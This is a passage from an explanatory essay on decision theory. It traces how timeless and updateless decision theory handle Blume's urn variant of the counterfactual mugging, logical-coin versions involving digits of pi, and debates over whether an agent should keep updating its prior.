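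The sceptical reader accepted the general point but asked which principle the urn case was meant to test. One commenter thought Blume was working backwards by offering a strange case and asking others to find a principle that fitted it. Another saw the case as a challenge to repair the best method available. According to a further comment, a boundary case may have no clear answer if its concepts are vague. That worry has some force here, because "what you believed beforehand" is vague for a marble you have wondered about all your life, though it is precise for a coin toss.

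One commenter thought that an AI system would still need a precise answer. If designers don't know which decision method a self-rewriting AI would settle on, they will find it hard to prove that the AI will stay safe. A rival AI might also set up a situation like Omega's to trick it into destroying itself. A reader asked why the designers couldn't write the improved version from the start. The answer was that they want the system to cope with situations they haven't foreseen, so they can't write a special rule for each one.

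## How timeless and updateless decision theory answer Blume's question

The day before Blume's post, Yudkowsky published a list of unsolved problems that included the counterfactual mugging. His theory implied taking one box in Newcomb's Problem, but it gave him no way to justify paying Omega in the mugging. On 13 August 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, posted an alternative theory under which an agent does pay. Dai said he wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon.

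### Choosing the output of a computation

Under timeless decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of the computation that you and the predictor's model of you both carry out. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary from 19 August 2009, Yudkowsky used the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. If you haven't done the multiplication yourself, you learn what the calculator on Venus shows by seeing 56,088 on Mars, even if you already knew exactly how each calculator starts out. On a standard causal analysis, once you know those starting states, reading one display should give you no new information about the other. Yudkowsky concluded that a causal diagram needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with both displays depending on it.

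In Newcomb's problem, you are one calculator and Omega's model of you is the other. To evaluate an option, you set the shared node to that option and work out what follows. If the node is set to "one-box", Omega's model one-boxed too, so the opaque box is full and you get $1,000,000. If it is set to "two-box", you get $1,000. A causal decision theorist changes only the physical act. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out that this cuts the link between the act and the source code Omega examined, so the theorist assigns the same base rate to the box being full whatever they do.

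The theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. In the smoking case, the lesion isn't a result of your computation, so setting the node to "smoke" leaves your risk of cancer unchanged, and you can smoke.

One weakness is that you have to suppose a computation returns something it may not return. Yudkowsky admitted that his account of how to draw the diagrams was incomplete. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly complains that a successor theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doesn't explain how to calculate probabilities under a mathematically false supposition. He asks why they don't instead suppose that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is close to how Blume puts it.

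### Why the theory didn't pay Omega

Yudkowsky's July post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, opens with Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case he said the theory could handle. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers to take you to town for $100. Once you get there, you will have no selfish reason to pay, and if the driver can tell that you won't, he leaves you behind. Under Yudkowsky's theory, you should pay, and you don't need a precommitment to do so.

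The mugging looks similar, but there is an important difference. Whether the driver rescued you depends on the output of your computation, whereas the way the coin landed doesn't. The formula in Yudkowsky's August summary weighs each outcome by its probability if your computation returns a given act, given the rest of the universe. When Omega asks for money, the rest of the universe includes a coin that landed tails:

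- Paying: 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100
- Refusing: $0

Yudkowsky was sure that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but he wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." He wanted to decide using the probability the result had before he learned it. He had no formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on what he would decide in another. Blume's urn adds a difficulty because there are several earlier states of knowledge to choose from.

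Two other problems on the list concern groups of agents. In the first, from the economist Robin Hanson, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. If six of them agree to take a sixth each, two of the six can offer the excluded four an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves. A similar counteroffer can break up any majority, so no division is stable. In the second, each agent wants its choice to depend on how the other agent's choice depends on its own, which leads to an infinite regress. Yudkowsky's theory worked only when one agent's behaviour depended in a simple way on the other's choice, or when the two agents were in symmetrical positions.

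### Choosing without updating

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts from an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The AI has a weighted list of programs, each describing a way the world might be. For each possible output, it works out how all the programs would run if S returned that output on its present input, then picks the output with the best weighted result. It never sets a program's weight to 0 because of something it has seen. The AI can ignore any program that doesn't depend on what S returns for this input, because the choice makes no difference there.

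Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. With Nesov's labels for the coin, where Omega asks for money on tails, the expected balances are:

- Paying: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's original calculation. The AI has received "tails" as its input, but the heads program still matters because Omega's prediction in that program depends on what S does when it receives "tails". Even if Omega is imperfect, paying has the higher expected value as long as deciding to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

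Another of Dai's examples shows that this agent can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the AI has to give the probability of red before each draw. Its best policy is to give 1/2 for the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, just as an agent that updated would. A prediction made after a red ball affects the score only in worlds where a red ball came first, so the AI can ignore the other worlds when choosing that prediction. Updating and updateless agents act differently in the mugging because what you do in one world affects your payoff in another.

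The August version chose an output only for the input it had received. *UDT1.01*, a later series on the theory, quotes Dai's admission that he had assumed that choosing this way would also produce the best overall policy, until he found an apparent counterexample. The revised version picks the policy first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of a policy f as:

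EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible outcome, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best policy before considering any input, then only has to look up what that policy prescribes.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* entry names Dai as the theory's inventor. Dai credited Nesov with solving the mugging without updating, and himself only with understanding the idea and restating it more clearly. Yudkowsky wrote in his August summary that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems.

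### Two readings of the urn

Dai's post doesn't discuss Blume's urn, but the same method applies to it. The answer depends on whether Omega, when the marble is red, bases its prediction on the price chart you would actually see or on the one a blue marble would have produced.

Let r be your prior probability of red and h a possible chart. Let d(h) be 1 if you would pay after seeing h and being told "blue", and 0 if you would refuse. If Omega uses the same chart in either case, a policy is worth:

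1000 × Σ d(h) × [r × P(h | red) − (1 − r) × P(h | blue)]

The sum runs over all possible charts, so you can decide whether to pay separately for each one. You should pay after h when the bracket is positive, which happens exactly when P(red | h) is above 0.5. The chart therefore counts as evidence, and you refuse to pay if it implies a probability of 0.3 for red.

If Omega uses a chart from a blue-marble world, P(h | blue) appears in both terms:

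1000 × Σ d(h) × [r × P(h | blue) − (1 − r) × P(h | blue)]
= 1000 × (2r − 1) × Σ d(h) × P(h | blue)

The chart can no longer change the sign. If r is 0.6, you should pay whatever the chart shows.

To illustrate the contrast with invented figures, suppose there are only two charts, low and high, and your prior for red is 0.6. A red marble produces the low chart 20% of the time, and a blue one produces it 70% of the time. Seeing the low chart then lowers the probability of red to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3, while seeing the high chart raises it to 0.8.

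| Policy when Omega asks | Value if Omega uses the same chart (utilons) | Value if Omega uses a blue-world chart (utilons) |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |
| Pay only after the low chart | −160 | +140 |
| Pay only after the high chart | +360 | +60 |
| Always pay | +200 | +200 |

The best policy with the same chart is to pay only after a high one, whereas with a blue-world chart it is always to pay. A low chart is evidence for blue in both cases, but in the second it is also part of the situation in which Omega tests you. Refusing after a low chart would then lose you the prize in many of the worlds where the marble is red.

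Omega's statement that the marble is blue doesn't count on either reading. Omega asks for payment only after making that statement, so every value of d(h) already assumes you have heard it. Like the chart, your own research counts if Omega holds your findings fixed, but not if Omega predicts what you would do with the findings a blue marble would have led to.

### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

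All of this assumes the prior of 0.6. Nesov made the choice of prior harder in September 2009 with the version of the mugging that uses the 10,000th digit of pi. The digit is 8, and since an even digit counts as tails, Omega asks you to pay. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could never have been odd. Nesov argued that you could treat the two cases alike, since Omega can change the answer to "is the digit odd?" inside a model of you and see what the model does. Applying that method to the urn would change the reported colour but not the chart, as on the first reading.

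A commenter asked Nesov whether you should also pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0. Omega can run your decision procedure on a message saying that a digit is odd, so the question of what you would do if you were told that has a definite answer. The question of what you would do if 1 were even may not, because the answer would depend on how Omega's own program handled the impossibility.

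*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that has to write its successor. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay when the digit is even. Choosing to pay is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI gives each outcome a 50% chance, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so it writes a successor that pays. By the time Omega asks for the money, the successor may find the answer as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, but it is still supposed to pay. The post concludes that reflective consistency seems to require a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements, and calls this conclusion startling.

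One reply to the post argues that if the fact had been as simple as 1 = 1, the AI would have known it when writing the successor and would never have taken the bet. What the successor should ignore therefore depends on what the AI didn't know at that point. In a later discussion, a commenter thought it sensible to refuse a mugging over the first digit of pi.

The successor can still work out the digit for other purposes. Participants discussed this problem at a September 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent that inherits its creators' prior should pay in the mugging but calculate the digit before taking an ordinary bet on it. The proposed algorithm can do both because it chooses a program to run next, rather than just a final answer. If it is offered a $100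 bet at even odds that the digit is even, it can choose a program that calculates the digit and bets only if it will win. Before the calculation, that program has an expected value of $50, compared with zero for betting without calculating.

If the right prior is the one held when someone fixed the decision method, an AI's designers can at least say when that was, but Blume's agent has been revising an estimate throughout life and has no obvious date to choose.

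### Whether to keep updating

Consistency alone doesn't identify the right prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) examines when a plan that is best before the data arrive remains best afterwards. In ordinary statistical problems, where nobody is predicting your choice, this holds for a Bayesian with any prior. For minimax rules, which guard against the worst case, the paper's consistent method is to update a "least favourable" prior. That prior comes from the decision problem rather than from anyone's beliefs, and there may be more than one.

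In the urn case, guarding against the worst payoff means refusing to pay, and any prior probability of red up to 0.5 is least favourable. You could instead guard against the largest regret, the gap between what you get and the best you could have got. If Omega gives you the prize with the same probability that you pay, you would then pay with probability one half, and the least favourable prior would be exactly 0.5. Both methods avoid Blume's question by ignoring anything you have learned about the marble.

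A related approach replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested such an agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box. One-boxing was the better policy when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, and the agent consistently chose the better policy both above and below that threshold. This is evidence that choosing whole policies works in practice, but the agent had full information about the payoffs, and Newcomb's problem doesn't involve paying after bad news.

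The strongest reason to keep updating is that your prior may be bad. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, which the AI researcher Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, says updateless decision theory works well on clearly defined problems that are likely under the prior, but objects that the theory "in some senses, does not learn". Suppose your prior gives you an equal chance of living on Earth, where Omega plays Nesov's game, or in Lizard World, where the lizards reward people whose policy is to update as usual. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth should refuse Omega, however much evidence it has that it isn't in Lizard World. The lizards have the same role as No-mega, but an agent that never updates can't dismiss them as a remote possibility if its prior gave them a substantial probability.

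In a comment on Martín Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant of anything. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, and can act on what it learns whenever its prior favours doing so. This answers the objection that an updateless agent must stay ignorant, but not the worry about Lizard World, where the bad prior determines which lessons the agent may act on.

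Supporters of the open-minded approach would let the prior change in some cases, such as when the agent thinks of a new possibility or finds better principles for setting priors. A stronger proposal is that the agent should eventually update on every fact. The standard objection is that an agent expecting to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. The reply is that this objection assumes the agent already trusts its prior. If designers wanted an AI to use humanity's prior but couldn't tell which of two candidates that was, they would want it to find out and switch. Demski continued this work in *Geometric UDT*, posted in November 2025.

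Eventual updating would also limit how long an agent keeps paying. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and would have come every week with $10,000 had the coin landed heads. A strictly updateless agent that accepts the first request accepts all the others. An agent that eventually updates on every fact might pay for the first few weeks, but at some point would take the tails result into account and stop.
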